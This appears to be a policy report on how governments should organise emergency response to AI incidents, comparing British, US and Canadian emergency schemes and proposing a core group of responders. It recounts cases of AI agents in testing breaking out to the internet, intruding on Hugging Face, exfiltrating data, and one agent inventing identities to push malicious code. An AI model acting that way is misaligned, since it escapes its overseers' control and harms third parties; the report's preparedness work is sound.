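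Most of these governments can watch for AI risks, but fewer than half have a settled way to respond when one materialises. The figure of about ten may be too high. The indicator combines six facts: whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have agreed how to coordinate, whether they have held an exercise with an AI scenario, and whether they have handled a real incident, reviewed one and restored a system afterwards. The researchers did not publish a separate total for each. A country needs a plan to reach either of the top two tiers, but it does not need all of the other five. For example, a country that has a plan, has handled an incident and has reviewed it qualifies for tier A even if its agencies have no agreement on coordination and have never held an exercise.

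A plan or rule counts only if it mentions AI, so a country that would use its ordinary cyber or civil emergency arrangements gets no credit for them, however good they are. The researchers also warn that finding no evidence of an arrangement does not prove that a country has none, which matters for governments that keep their emergency plans secret. The results for cross-border exercises are more informative, because tier A in that category requires a country to have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. Only seven of the 24 had done so and also had a sharing agreement or a joint warning with another country. No indicator covers whether AI companies must take part in a response.

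The position in the five places at the start of December 2026 was as follows.

| Government | Who receives an alert | Who coordinates | Named participants | Whom the law binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No permanent AI desk; Emil Michael is designing a reporting system | CISA, the FBI and the intelligence director's office for cyber attacks; no settled lead for other AI incidents | Federal agencies; AI companies by invitation or under the accord | No AI-specific duty to report or attend |
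| United States (states) | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: an office in the financial regulator | Neither reporting law appoints a coordinator | None beyond the developer and the office that takes the report | Frontier developers must report: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre and sector regulators for cyber incidents | Not settled for AI; three bodies are drawing up a response | The digital ministry, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute | Operators of essential services must report; a bill would add large data centres, and planned amendments would cover AI incidents |
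| European Union | AI Office for the most powerful models; national authorities for high-risk systems | No AI emergency coordinator; EU-CyCLONe for large cyber attacks | Regulators, national cyber agencies and a scientific panel | Developers must report and answer the AI Office; no duty to join a joint response |
| China | Cyberspace Administration, through its hotline and local offices | State Council for the gravest cases; probably the Cyberspace Administration for AI | Government bodies at each level | Network operators must report within hours; all organisations have a general duty to help in emergencies |
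| Australia | Signals Directorate for cyber incidents; no AI contact point | National Office of Cyber Security for cyber incidents; no entry for AI | Lead ministers and agencies for each hazard | Critical infrastructure operators must report within 12 or 72 hours; foreign AI developers have no matching duty |

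## How do other fields decide who must attend?

Other fields have brought organisations into emergency response in four main ways. A law can list them, as Britain's civil emergency law does. A permit to operate can require them to be ready, as under US rules on oil and pipelines. They can sign an agreement with one another, as Canada's phone companies did under pressure from a minister. Officials can also invite them once an emergency has begun, as the US government does when it asks companies to help with major cyber attacks. Most of these schemes require organisations to plan or to keep someone reachable by phone, but very few require anyone to attend.

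### Britain's list of responders

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* sorts responders into two categories. Category 1 covers public bodies that deal with most emergencies, such as councils, police forces, fire services, ambulance trusts and the Environment Agency. Category 2 includes many private companies, such as electricity and gas networks, water companies, phone networks, railway operators, airports and harbours.

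Category 1 responders must assess the risk of emergencies, keep plans for dealing with them, publish as much of this as would be useful, and have a way to warn the public. Category 2 responders only have to co-operate with Category 1 responders and give them information.

*The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Contingency Planning) Regulations 2005* bring both categories together in local resilience forums, one for each police area in England and Wales, with London counting as a single area. At least once every six months, each forum must hold a meeting and invite every member's chief officer. A Category 1 responder must attend that meeting "so far as is reasonably practicable", or have another responder represent it. A Category 2 responder has the same duty only if all the Category 1 responders in the area have invited it. For other forum meetings, members need only consider whether attending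 is appropriate.

This duty to attend applies to a planning meeting, not to the groups that run the response to an actual flood or explosion. Police and fire crews join that response under other laws and their own doctrine, and a power company usually joins because its cables are down.

Ministers can also order a Category 1 body to carry out one of its functions to prevent or limit an emergency, and the order can require a Category 2 company to co-operate or hand over information. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the order in draft. If there is no time for that, a minister can issue a written direction with the same effect, which lapses after 21 days. The direction is the closest the Act comes to a call-out, but it applies only to organisations already on the list, so a minister could not use it to bring in an AI developer that turned out to be needed during an incident.

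If a listed body neglects its duties, a minister or any other listed responder can take it to the High Court, which can make any order it thinks appropriate. Ministers can also demand an explanation from the body. Neither remedy helps much during an emergency, and a council has good reason not to sue a power company whose help it will need again.

The government is reviewing the Act. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views that opened on 14 July, describes weaknesses in the forums. They are not legal entities and cannot direct their members. Some partners engage much more than others, and "the system relies on voluntary co-operation". The document also says that Part 1 of the Act, which contains the list, makes collaboration more than optional. Both can be true because the law requires responders to co-operate but lets them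 agree on how, and a responder can agree to very little. The Cabinet Office gives no attendance figures, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

Some members' boundaries do not match those of the police, so they also have to deal with several forums at once, which stretches their staff. An AI developer would face an extreme version of this problem, since people use its products in every forum's area. The regulations partly address this by letting a Category 2 company and all the Category 1 responders in an area sign a protocol that changes how the company's duties apply there. The protocol can include contact details and the timing of co-operation.

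Britain's national arrangements have no statutory basis, which is a bigger difficulty for AI. Each major risk is assigned to a lead government department, whose minister answers to Parliament for how well it prepares and responds. The Cabinet Office considers this effective because the department with the expertise is also in charge, but it asked respondents what effects the lack of a legal basis has had. An incident with AI agents would probably be a national matter from its first hour, so the response would need binding rules less at the local level, where Britain has them, than at the national level.

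The call for views also asked which organisations should join either category, and whether the Act should cover more operators of critical infrastructure. The questions were open-ended, so respondents could propose AI developers or data-centre companies. The consultation closed on 4 October, and the government promised to respond within 12 weeks, by 27 December 2026. The Cabinet Office warns that changes to the Act would require new primary legislation, but section 13 lets ministers add a responder to the list by order if both Houses approve.

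### Oil ships and the qualified individual

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress made oil companies arrange their emergency response before they could trade. The resulting federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, bar the ships they cover from carrying oil in US waters, or transferring it in a US port, unless the ship operates under a response plan that the Coast Guard has approved.

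The plan must name a "qualified individual" and at least one alternate, and one of them must be available at any hour. Both must speak fluent English, know the plan, have training in the role and, with a small exception for Canadian ships, be in the United States. The owner must also give each of them a document granting full authority to hire the clean-up companies named in the plan, deal with the federal official in charge of the spill, and commit the money that the response needs. This is meant to avoid waiting for spending approval from the shipping company's head office, which may be overseas and closed for the night.

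The qualified individual for a ship works on shore and may never see the vessel. Owners can hire an outside firm to provide one. The rule is stricter for land-based sites, where the individual must also be able to reach the facility in a reasonable time, according to the regulation on FindLaw. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Under FRP, what is the definition of a qualified individual?* sets out the individual's duties at the facilities the agency regulates, including drawing on company funds immediately and directing the clean-up until someone properly takes over.

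Ship owners must secure clean-up crews and equipment in advance, by contract or in another approved way, so that the person with authority to hire responders has some available. For a worst-case spill from a ship whose main cargo is oil, the first equipment must be ready to leave within two hours of a call and able to arrive within 12 hours in the busiest ports and within 24 hours in most other waters near the coast. Under one of the approved arrangements, the clean-up company must let the Coast Guard check by tests, inspections and exercises that the equipment is available.

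The owner must keep those contracts in force to operate under the plan, and loses the right to carry oil if they lapse. This is the strongest sanction in any of the schemes discussed here. It takes effect before any spill, and a company cannot treat it as a fine to weigh against the cost of compliance.

Such a condition need not bring an industry to a halt, because the rules can allow exceptions. While the Coast Guard considers a plan, it can let a ship keep working for up to two years if the owner certifies in writing that response resources are in place. It can also authorise a single voyage to an area that the plan does not cover. The rules also protect the qualified individual from being held responsible for the quality of the owner's plan, and few people would want the job without that protection.

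The scheme took years to build. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, seventeen months after the spill. Interim ship rules followed in 1993 and final ones in January 1996.

### Pipelines and the coordinator on call

The pipeline rules came much faster. On 8 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had halted its pipelines because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The shutdown disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast for days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security as well as running airport checks, issued a directive on 26 May, according to the Federal Register. It required critical pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, review their defences and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour. Operators had seven days from the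 directive's effective date to send TSA the coordinator's name, phone number and email address.

Before the attack, TSA had only voluntary guidelines. It did not track who followed them, and critics complained that adoption was uneven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

TSA could act within 18 days because a law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had already given it the power. The law allows TSA to issue a security directive immediately, without public notice or comment, if it decides that transport security requires one. A government board must then ratify the directive, as it did for the 2024 version, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives*.

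TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024) requires the coordinator to be a US citizen eligible for a security clearance, which allows officials to share secret intelligence. The coordinator receives that intelligence, coordinates security inside the company, and works with police and emergency services. Unlike the oil rules, the directive does not require the company to give this person authority to spend money or shut anything down. Officials can expect to reach the coordinator at any hour, but the coordinator may have to ask someone else for a decision.

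The directive requires operators to report an incident within 24 hours of identifying it, even if they are still investigating whether it was malicious, suspicious or harmless. A rule like this would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI spent 30 days on that kind of checking before it told Services Australia anything. But the duty covers only systems that the operator runs or maintains, so an AI company under an exact copy of the rule would not have to report that its agent had entered somebody else's website.

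TSA has revised its directives easily. The 2021 directive gave operators 12 hours to report an incident, and TSA later extended the limit to 24 hours. The 2024 version clarified that the coordinator and alternates could share the round-the-clock duty. It was due to expire after a year, and TSA issued a successor in May 2025.

The arrangement has been much harder to make permanent. TSA proposed a lasting rule for pipelines, railways and buses in November 2024 but had not finished it by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then the agency had issued more than twenty cyber security directives for pipelines and railways. The proposed rule would cover about 293 operators, including 115 pipeline operators, and most would need a coordinator. A separate proposal from CISA would require an estimated 316,000 organisations to report serious cyber incidents, but none would have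 to name a coordinator. An agency can keep an up-to-date list of a few hundred people and phone them, but it could not do much with a list of 316,000.

### The Canadian telecoms agreement

On 8 July 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, had a nationwide network failure. The outage lasted more than 15 hours and affected millions of customers, including small businesses and emergency services, according to York University. The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave Rogers and the other large carriers 60 days to agree on how they would help one another in future outages.

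The companies met the deadline. According to evidence Rogers gave the Competition Tribunal, they delivered a signed memorandum of understanding to the government on 7 September, and it took effect two days later. Telecom Review Americas' *Canada Enforces New Telecom Reliability Measures* names the twelve signatories, including Bell, Telus and Rogers.

The agreement has three parts. Emergency roaming lets customers of a failed network call, text and use data on a competitor's network. Mutual assistance covers other help between companies, and a communications protocol covers what they tell the public and the government. The agreement took nine weeks, but roaming also required separate deals between pairs of companies whose networks overlap, for which the memorandum allowed another nine months.

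Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Memorandum of Understanding on Telecommunications Reliability* states in its opening that the minister "has directed the Parties to reach agreements", so the companies did not volunteer. Champagne also controlled the radio licences that mobile companies depend on. Rogers had a particular reason to please him that summer, because it was trying to buy Shaw, another signatory, and the deal needed his consent to a transfer of licences. Rogers cited the memorandum to the tribunal examining the merger.

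Carriers also faced the threat of legislation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne on Canada's telecommunications reliability agenda* (2022) links to Bill C-26, which would have allowed the government to give carriers binding orders to protect their networks. The bill lapsed in January 2025, and the government had to introduce another. By then the agreement was more than two years old, which is a fair argument for signing an agreement first and legislating later.

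Companies use the agreement. Those that give or receive help must report to the CRTC, Canada's telecoms regulator, within 30 days. CRTC staff reminded them of this in a letter of 30 January, *Telecom* (2026). The CRTC's *Emergency Roaming and Mutual Assistance Reports* includes a report from Telus about an incident on 26 February 2026, when a truck with an oversized load tore down phone and power lines near Chetwynd, British Columbia. The CRTC's *Rapports sur l'itinérance en cas d'urgence et l'assistance mutuelle* lists another report, which Rogers filed in June. The damage near Chetwynd was a far smaller test than a national network failure, so these reports show little about how the agreement would work in one.

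A technical problem could still prevent emergency roaming from working in a repeat of the 2022 outage. When the core of a network fails but its radio masts keep transmitting, phones may keep trying to connect to that network instead of a working one. A 2025 document filed with the CRTC discusses a recommendation to review emergency roaming after its first use, including whether the company whose network failed should have to switch off its masts. If this had not been settled beforehand, other companies' willingness to help would achieve little.

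### The US cyber coordination group

The US government can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a serious cyber attack. President Obama created this arrangement in July 2016 through Presidential Policy Directive 41, which also divides the work between CISA, the FBI and the intelligence director's office. Each group lasts only for one incident or a set of related incidents.

Senior committees of the National Security Council can order that a group be formed, as can the interagency body that coordinates cyber response, and two or more of the agencies that normally sit on that body can request one. Officials must also form a group if a significant incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have met that last test, so someone in government would have had to decide that it warranted a group.

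The usual members are the three lead agencies and the department responsible for any industry under attack. Directive 41 allows them to bring in state governments, foreign partners and private companies if the incident requires it. Federal response agencies are also supposed to share incident information with one another, as TSA notes in its pipeline directive. Directive 41 places no such duty on companies, which can decline to join without breaking any rule.

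Private companies first joined a group in 2021. That March, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Tens of thousands of American organisations ran Exchange on their own machines, and many were small and had no security staff. The White House formed a group and announced on 17 March that it had invited companies to take part. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, stood the group down on 19 April. She said the companies' involvement had sped up a one-click tool from Microsoft that helped customers protect their servers.

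The Exchange response is good evidence that companies can be useful inside such a group, since only Microsoft could have produced an official fix for its own software so quickly. But it is weak evidence that an invitation is enough to get a company to take part, because Microsoft's customers were under attack, the flaws were already public, and staying away would have looked terrible. OpenAI, by contrast, did not know in mid-July 2026 that it was involved, so it had no reason to ask to join, and officials without Hugging Face's server records would have had no particular reason to invite it.

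### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Speed of adoption | Who is covered | What an absentee risks | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British list | Act in 2004, regulations in force in November 2005 | Public bodies and utilities on the list | A court order; no fixed penalty | Ministers add responders by order, with a vote in both Houses |
| Oil-spill plans | Law after 17 months, final ship rules after almost seven years | Ships carrying oil in US waters, including foreign ones, and many land facilities | Loss of the right to carry or handle oil | New regulations, usually after public comment |
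| Pipeline directives | 18 days | Operators that TSA has told are critical | Civil penalties | TSA reissues the directive, so far about once a year |
| Canadian agreement | Nine weeks, plus up to nine months for roaming deals | The twelve companies that signed | Trouble with the minister and the regulator | The companies negotiate a new text |
| US cyber group | Days, once officials decide to form one | Whoever officials invite | Nothing beyond embarrassment | Officials can change the membership at any time |

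The pipeline directive was both compulsory and the fastest of the standing schemes to come into force. It is a strong counterexample to the claim, often made by people who prefer voluntary arrangements for AI, that binding rules take too long. Passing a new law or completing a full public rulemaking takes years, but an agency that already holds an emergency power can bind companies in less than three weeks, and a minister who controls licences can get signatures in about two months. The US government had neither power over AI developers in July 2026. Its October statement on notification and repair came 80 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

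Acting quickly had drawbacks, though. TSA consulted nobody before the first directive, has had to keep renewing the series, and asked for less than the oil rules do. A regulator can reasonably demand a list of phone numbers in a hurry, but requiring companies to give an employee power over their money and operations raises harder questions about liability and cost. Congress and the Coast Guard needed years to settle those questions for oil.

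### What would carry over to AI companies

The qualified individual is the role that transfers best to AI incidents. A ship's representative works from shore, so an AI developer's could work from anywhere with a secure connection. This person would need authority to spend money, pause tests and release technical records. A contact without that authority, like the pipeline coordinator, could take a warning but could not stop an AI agent.

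Advance contracts would also work for AI incidents, mainly to the benefit of victims. They would have spared Hugging Face the search for forensic specialists and for an AI model that would help. Under an agreement like Canada's, developers could promise one another's victims quick access to models that will analyse an attack, and agree in advance how to check who counts as a victim. This would be roughly equivalent to emergency roaming. Phone companies agree to help rivals partly because any of them could have the next outage. AI developers have a similar reason, since both OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

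A law could define frontier developers by what they do and on what scale, as California's law already roughly does for reporting. The British list identifies phone companies by what they do, covering anyone who provides a public network for telephone services. It leaves out small airports, those that handle fewer than 50,000 passengers and less than 10,000 tonnes of freight a year. It identifies electricity companies by the licences they hold, which would not work for AI developers because no licence exists.

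Other features depend on geography. Local forums suit floods and chemical fires because those happen in a particular place, and the rule that a facility's representative must be able to reach the site requires a physical site. An escaped agent may be running in one country, on hardware rented from a company in another, and attacking a third. The equipment deadlines in the oil rules are based on help travelling by road and sea, so an AI version would have to count the time until a person with the right access joins a secure call.

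The oil rules' sanction is the hardest part to copy. It works because oil has to arrive in a port, where the Coast Guard can turn a ship away, whatever flag it flies. A government could similarly forbid a company to sell an AI model until it had an approved response plan. But the Hugging Face attack and the false tip to the Philadelphia police came out of companies' internal testing, before or apart from any sale. To cover such tests, the condition would have to apply to training and testing advanced models, or to renting the computing power for that work. Nuclear regulators do something like this when they make emergency staffing a term of a plant's licence, but they have the advantage that nobody can legally run a reactor without one.

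## Which organisations does an AI response need?

A government that wants to bind organisations in advance, by any of these routes, first has to decide which ones it needs. It is safer to start from the work that a response involves, then find who can do it, than to list the organisations that seem important. Such a list would probably have left out JFrog, which is neither an AI developer nor a utility. OpenAI's agents broke through JFrog's software on their way to the internet, and only JFrog could issue an official repair. The release notes for a later version of the software credit OpenAI with finding eight security flaws, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

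### Who can do the work

A response involves six jobs. Somebody has to detect the problem and attribute it, which means finding out which AI system is responsible and who is running it, then contain the system and protect the people and organisations it has already reached. Hospitals, power grids and other essential services have to keep running, and someone who knows what is happening has to tell the public.

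| Job | Who holds the means | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The victim; whoever is running the AI system; compute providers, if they watch for unusual use | Hugging Face shut the agents out a week before OpenAI recognised them as its own |
| Attribute | The developer and the victim together; police and cyber agencies, which can compare reports from several victims | OpenAI and Hugging Face found the link by comparing evidence |
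| Contain | The developer or business running the system; compute providers; owners of other services the system is using | OpenAI stopped its tests; Hugging Face cut off access to its servers |
| Protect those affected | The victim, for its own users; cyber agencies; makers of flawed software | Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access keys; JFrog repaired its software |
| Keep services running | Operators of essential services and their regulators | None of the three main incidents interrupted an essential service |
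| Inform the public | The lead agency, the developer and the victim | Each organisation made its own announcement when it was ready |

Private companies hold most of these means, and no official in Washington or London can directly turn off a developer's agents. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls AI risk management "a public problem in private hands" in a chapter title, and the description fits containment best.

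Compute providers come closest to having a backup way to shut down a model. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) explains that a cloud customer specifies the work and the provider's machines carry it out. Frontier developers rely on partnerships with cloud companies, so a provider could stop a model by stopping the machines it runs on, even if the developer did not know anything was wrong. Providers also have information that officials lack. According to The Future Society, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. However, cutting off a whole developer could take down products that millions of people use, so the provider would want the developer's advice on which machines to stop.

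The business running an AI system is often a customer of the company that developed it, and each can do things the other cannot. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, separates their tasks in an incident. The business can disable the affected application or disconnect the AI from its other systems. The developer can withdraw access to the model, return to an earlier version known to be safe, or restrict what agents may do. If an agent that manages a hospital's appointments starts cancelling operations, the hospital can disconnect it within minutes, but only the developer can check whether other hospitals have the same problem.

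The hospital should act without waiting for an explanation. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It advises the owners of every AI system to decide, before they start using it, what they will do with it while the cause of a failure is being investigated.

AI security institutes usually act as advisers, but Britain's briefly operated the agents involved in an incident. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts the institute's August report on its own cyber tests, in which agents took unapproved actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval, but a human maintainer refused the code. On 28 July the institute noticed unusual data transfers, stopped the runs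 and isolated the machines, all within an hour. OpenAI was much slower on 19 July. The institute had an easier task because it had deliberately given the agents internet access and knew they were its own. It could also detect, attribute and contain the activity without contacting another organisation.

### Four tests for membership

Most incidents need several organisations. To choose them, it helps to ask whether each one controls a means of stopping the harm, holds information that nobody else has, has legal authority over others, or will bear the consequences.

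The tests should not count equally. Nobody else can replace an organisation that can stop the harm or one that has unique information, which is the best argument for binding them in advance to attend. Legal authority matters when somebody refuses to help, and officials can often use it remotely. An organisation that will only bear the consequences needs a prompt warning and a say over its own systems, but the response can begin without it.

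| Organisation | Can it stop the harm? | What might only it know? | Legal authority over others | Bears the consequences? | When to call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Yes, for models they run themselves | How the model behaves; records of what it did | None | Partly, through lawsuits and lost trust | Core |
| Largest compute providers | Yes, by stopping machines | Who is renting which machines | Only under their contracts | Seldom | Core |
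| National cyber agency | Seldom directly | Secret intelligence; reports from other victims | Varies by country | No | Core |
| AI security institute | Only in its own tests | Results of its tests on advanced models | Usually none | No | Core |
| Victim | Yes, on its own systems | What the intruder did there | None | Yes | Every time, once known |
| Businesses running the system | Yes, for their own use of it | What instructions and access they gave it | None | Often | Specialist: when their system is involved |
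| Makers of flawed software | Yes, by repairing it | How the software works | None | Partly | Specialist: when agents or attackers exploit their product |
| Hosts of openly released models | Only new downloads from their site | Who published a model or an altered copy | Only under their terms of use | Sometimes | Specialist: when the weights are public |
| Operators of essential services | They can disconnect their own systems | Which failures would endanger people | Little | Yes | Specialist: when their service is at risk |
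| Police | They can seize machines and arrest suspects | Victims' reports; criminal intelligence | Yes | No | Specialist: when they suspect a crime |
| Sector regulators | Through orders to companies | Weak points across an industry | Yes, in their sector | No | Specialist: when their sector is affected |
| Independent evaluators | No | Sometimes, how a model behaved in earlier tests | None | No | Specialist: mostly after containment |

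### The core and the specialists

The core group should be the national cyber agency, the AI security institute, the frontier developers and the largest compute providers. In the United States that might be about a dozen organisations, since some companies, such as Google, are both developers and compute providers. The lead agency would call all of them every time, and most could leave within an hour or two.

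An AI response needs to call every frontier developer because responders may not know which one made the model, as happened in July 2026. If Hugging Face had sent the suspicious addresses in its records to every large developer on 13 July, and each had been obliged to check them against its own systems, OpenAI would very probably have found the match that day. A group limited to the responsible developer could not have met until 20 July.

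A developer is also too large for one representative to know what all its teams know. OpenAI reports that around 26 May one of its internal teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders of its incident response had still not understood the problem in early July. A duty to attend would have to specify that the developer's representative must be able to reach both the researchers who watch the agents and the security department.

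The AI security institute's means of helping are less obvious than those of the other organisations. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, with moving from general principles to structured tests of advanced models, and says they combine technical expertise with a government's power to bring people together. In an emergency, the institute could tell the cyber agency whether a model was capable of what the victim was describing, without relying on the word of the company under suspicion. It can do this only for models it has tested. If the agents are the institute's own, as in July, another body needs to do the checking.

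In 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed two ways to keep the US government better informed. One is to create an emergency unit that would forecast dangerous AI capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The other is to place government auditors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators place resident inspectors at power plants. An auditor at OpenAI with access to its security records might have heard about the alert of 27 June in time to object to continuing the test. Auditors would mainly help with detection, though, because they could not shut a system down themselves.

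The victim belongs in every response, but no law can name it in advance. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia had reason to expect a duty to respond to an AI emergency. The victim is also the party least likely to need compelling. It does need an assurance that the core will not use its statements against it, especially when rivals of the company it suspects are listening. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's published analysis of the attack, so a victim and the company responsible can work together once they know what happened.

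The role of the police is the hardest to decide. They have strong legal powers, and victims often report to them first, as Hugging Face did. But many AI incidents involve no criminal, and investigators may want to keep secret evidence that other members need. The best solution is to treat police as specialists but require them to tell the core whenever a victim reports an attack that appears to involve AI agents. If the Reuters account of the FBI is right, that rule could have brought OpenAI in while its agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems.

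Independent evaluators can usually join the response later. During the July attack, answering METR's questions would have taken up the time of the few people who could stop it. But it would be worth phoning an evaluator that had already tested the same model.

### How the list changes with the incident

When agents act without instructions, somebody can usually stop them, but that person can be difficult to find. Most of the specialists are organisations whose services the agents used. OpenAI's agents picked up login details that other people had left exposed online. They also attacked one other service besides Hugging Face and got information out through a public screenshot service. A government could not have listed the screenshot service beforehand. The core therefore needs someone who can quickly find and warn companies that have never heard of it. National cyber agencies already do this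 in ordinary attacks. Police have less to do once it is clear that nobody was directing the agents.

A cyber attack in which criminals use a model as a tool needs a different group. If the attackers used the developer's own service, the developer can close their account and see what they asked the model to do. The attackers can then move to a competitor's model, which is another reason to have every large developer on the call. Police become more important because there are people to catch. If essential services are among the targets, their operators and regulators join too. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, argue that governments should settle how they will make decisions about such attacks before they know exactly what AI will make possible.

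Local officials may also belong on this list. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, by the US research institute RAND, describes seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Players took the role of US policymakers facing a fictional Chinese campaign that exploited public anger about AI, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. They struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and cyber intrusion apart in time to respond. The games also suggested that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends naming a lead for campaigns that cross state lines and building partnerships with AI developers beforehand. The games show an obvious gap in a purely federal list, though seven games cannot establish how often any of this would happen.

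Planning documents may not separate misuse from malfunction. NIST, for example, planned one set of recommendations for attacks on AI systems and another covering both misuse and malfunction. The technical advice for the two may overlap, since somebody has to stop a model in both cases, but the call-out lists should differ because misuse involves a suspect and a malfunction may not.

The list changes most when a model's weights are public. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Hugging Face ran such a model in July to analyse the attack. Neither the model's developer nor any government could have stopped it from doing so, and they could not stop an attacker from running one either.

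The developer's main contribution in such a case is information about how it trained the model and what the model can do. A host such as Hugging Face can take down the download page, which slows new users but does not affect existing copies. Compute providers can close the accounts of customers who are using the model for an attack. This may be the strongest means of containment left, but it may not last. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects today's most serious AI risks to come eventually from open models on consumer hardware, which no cloud company can switch off.

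Detection is harder as well. RAND researchers pointed out in 2025 that people can run and modify an open model with little oversight. Stolen weights would create much the same problem, and Wasil and colleagues warn that a leak could seriously weaken a government's ability to respond. Responders then turn from stopping the model to defending its possible targets. For that they mainly need software makers, operators of essential services and their regulators, as well as health agencies if the danger is biological. Many people with useful knowledge may be abroad, where a national duty to attend would not apply.

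### What happens if a member is missing?

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026), a pilot study, gives a first indication of how much a response depends on having all its parts. It uses a method from defence planning, in which planners collect crises that differ as much as possible and look for abilities that would help in many of them, rather than trying to predict the most likely crisis.

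The researchers chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, AI-enabled cyber attacks, AI-enabled biological threats, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Within each kind, they varied the scenarios on three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, these were whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had been improving itself. They defined a capability as an action a government can apply to a target, such as containing the systems through which people use a model. The full exercise would rate 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios.

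For each pairing, a rater first decides whether the scenario calls for the capability. If it does, the rater judges whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether the response would fail without it, how much it would help, and how much damage it would do to others. The team's own members did the rating and had time for only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. They describe the results as illustrative.

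They then ranked the capabilities under five rules that a government might adopt. One rule, for example, favours whatever helps without causing severe harm, and another counts only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came top under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule about changing the course of a crisis, where mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest of any capability.

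This suggests that the core group should include both officials who can bring people together and organisations that can switch systems off, such as developers and compute providers. The officials are useful in almost every incident but rarely end one. Developers and compute providers are the most likely to be decisive, although they will have nothing to do in many incidents.

Loss of control was the most demanding kind of crisis. In the worst scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were both useful and impossible to replace, so the absence of any one could make the response fail. Biological scenarios had few such capabilities. The researchers estimated that the gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyber attacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response.

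The figure of 12 out of 13 is a judgement by one or two people about crises that have never happened. It is also a count of government capabilities, and one organisation may supply several of them, so a response does not necessarily need twelve members. The direction of the finding is more believable than the number, because governments have dealt with many cyber attacks and disease outbreaks but have never had to regain control of an AI system that nobody could stop.

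Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking existing relationships with AI companies, businesses that use AI, software suppliers and allied regulators. They cite work by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that the response networks for the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyber attack and the COVID-19 pandemic all formed during the crisis. Including suppliers is sensible, given JFrog's part in July.

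### Whom do RAND's reports name?

Responding to loss of control requires the fullest set of organisations, but researchers have written much less about responding to it than about preventing it (Gruetzemacher, 2026). RAND published some of the main exceptions in 2025.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, divide the preparations among many organisations. They ask developers to draw up escalation procedures, train with them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments, developers and others should agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. Governments should also track computing resources and give employees of AI companies a protected way to raise concerns. Developers, AI security institutes and government departments should work together to improve coordination across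 sectors and countries, and outside researchers should help with safety work.

In October 2025 Boudreaux and colleagues published *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning*, which outlines a plan. Mengesha and colleagues used it as one source for the actions they rated, but criticised it for covering one kind of crisis in depth and omitting the others. A plan for loss of control alone would be of limited use in the first hours, when responders may not know whether they are dealing with a runaway system or a criminal.

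In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a related RAND exercise that focused on the top of government. They ran the same loss-of-control crisis four times, with players acting as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the US president in a crisis. The players recommended what the government should do.

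The exercise starts with a Principals Committee, whose members can give orders but cannot switch a model off themselves. In their report, Somani and colleagues include organisations that understand a model and can contain it among those they give tasks to. If a real committee met without the developer, it would be choosing among actions without knowing which were technically possible.

Somani and colleagues ask governments to track computing resources, but their recommendations do not give compute providers or victims a specific role. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. That is a strong reason to put compute providers in the core, since they would be the ones able to take those resources back.

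### Would a long list slow decisions?

A response with too many members may be slow. RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* lists the variety of organisations involved among the factors that can complicate planning for large cyber incidents. AI incidents would add competing developers, each with lawyers and trade secrets. They may also leave less time to respond, since an AI malfunction could spread across connected networks in minutes, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*.

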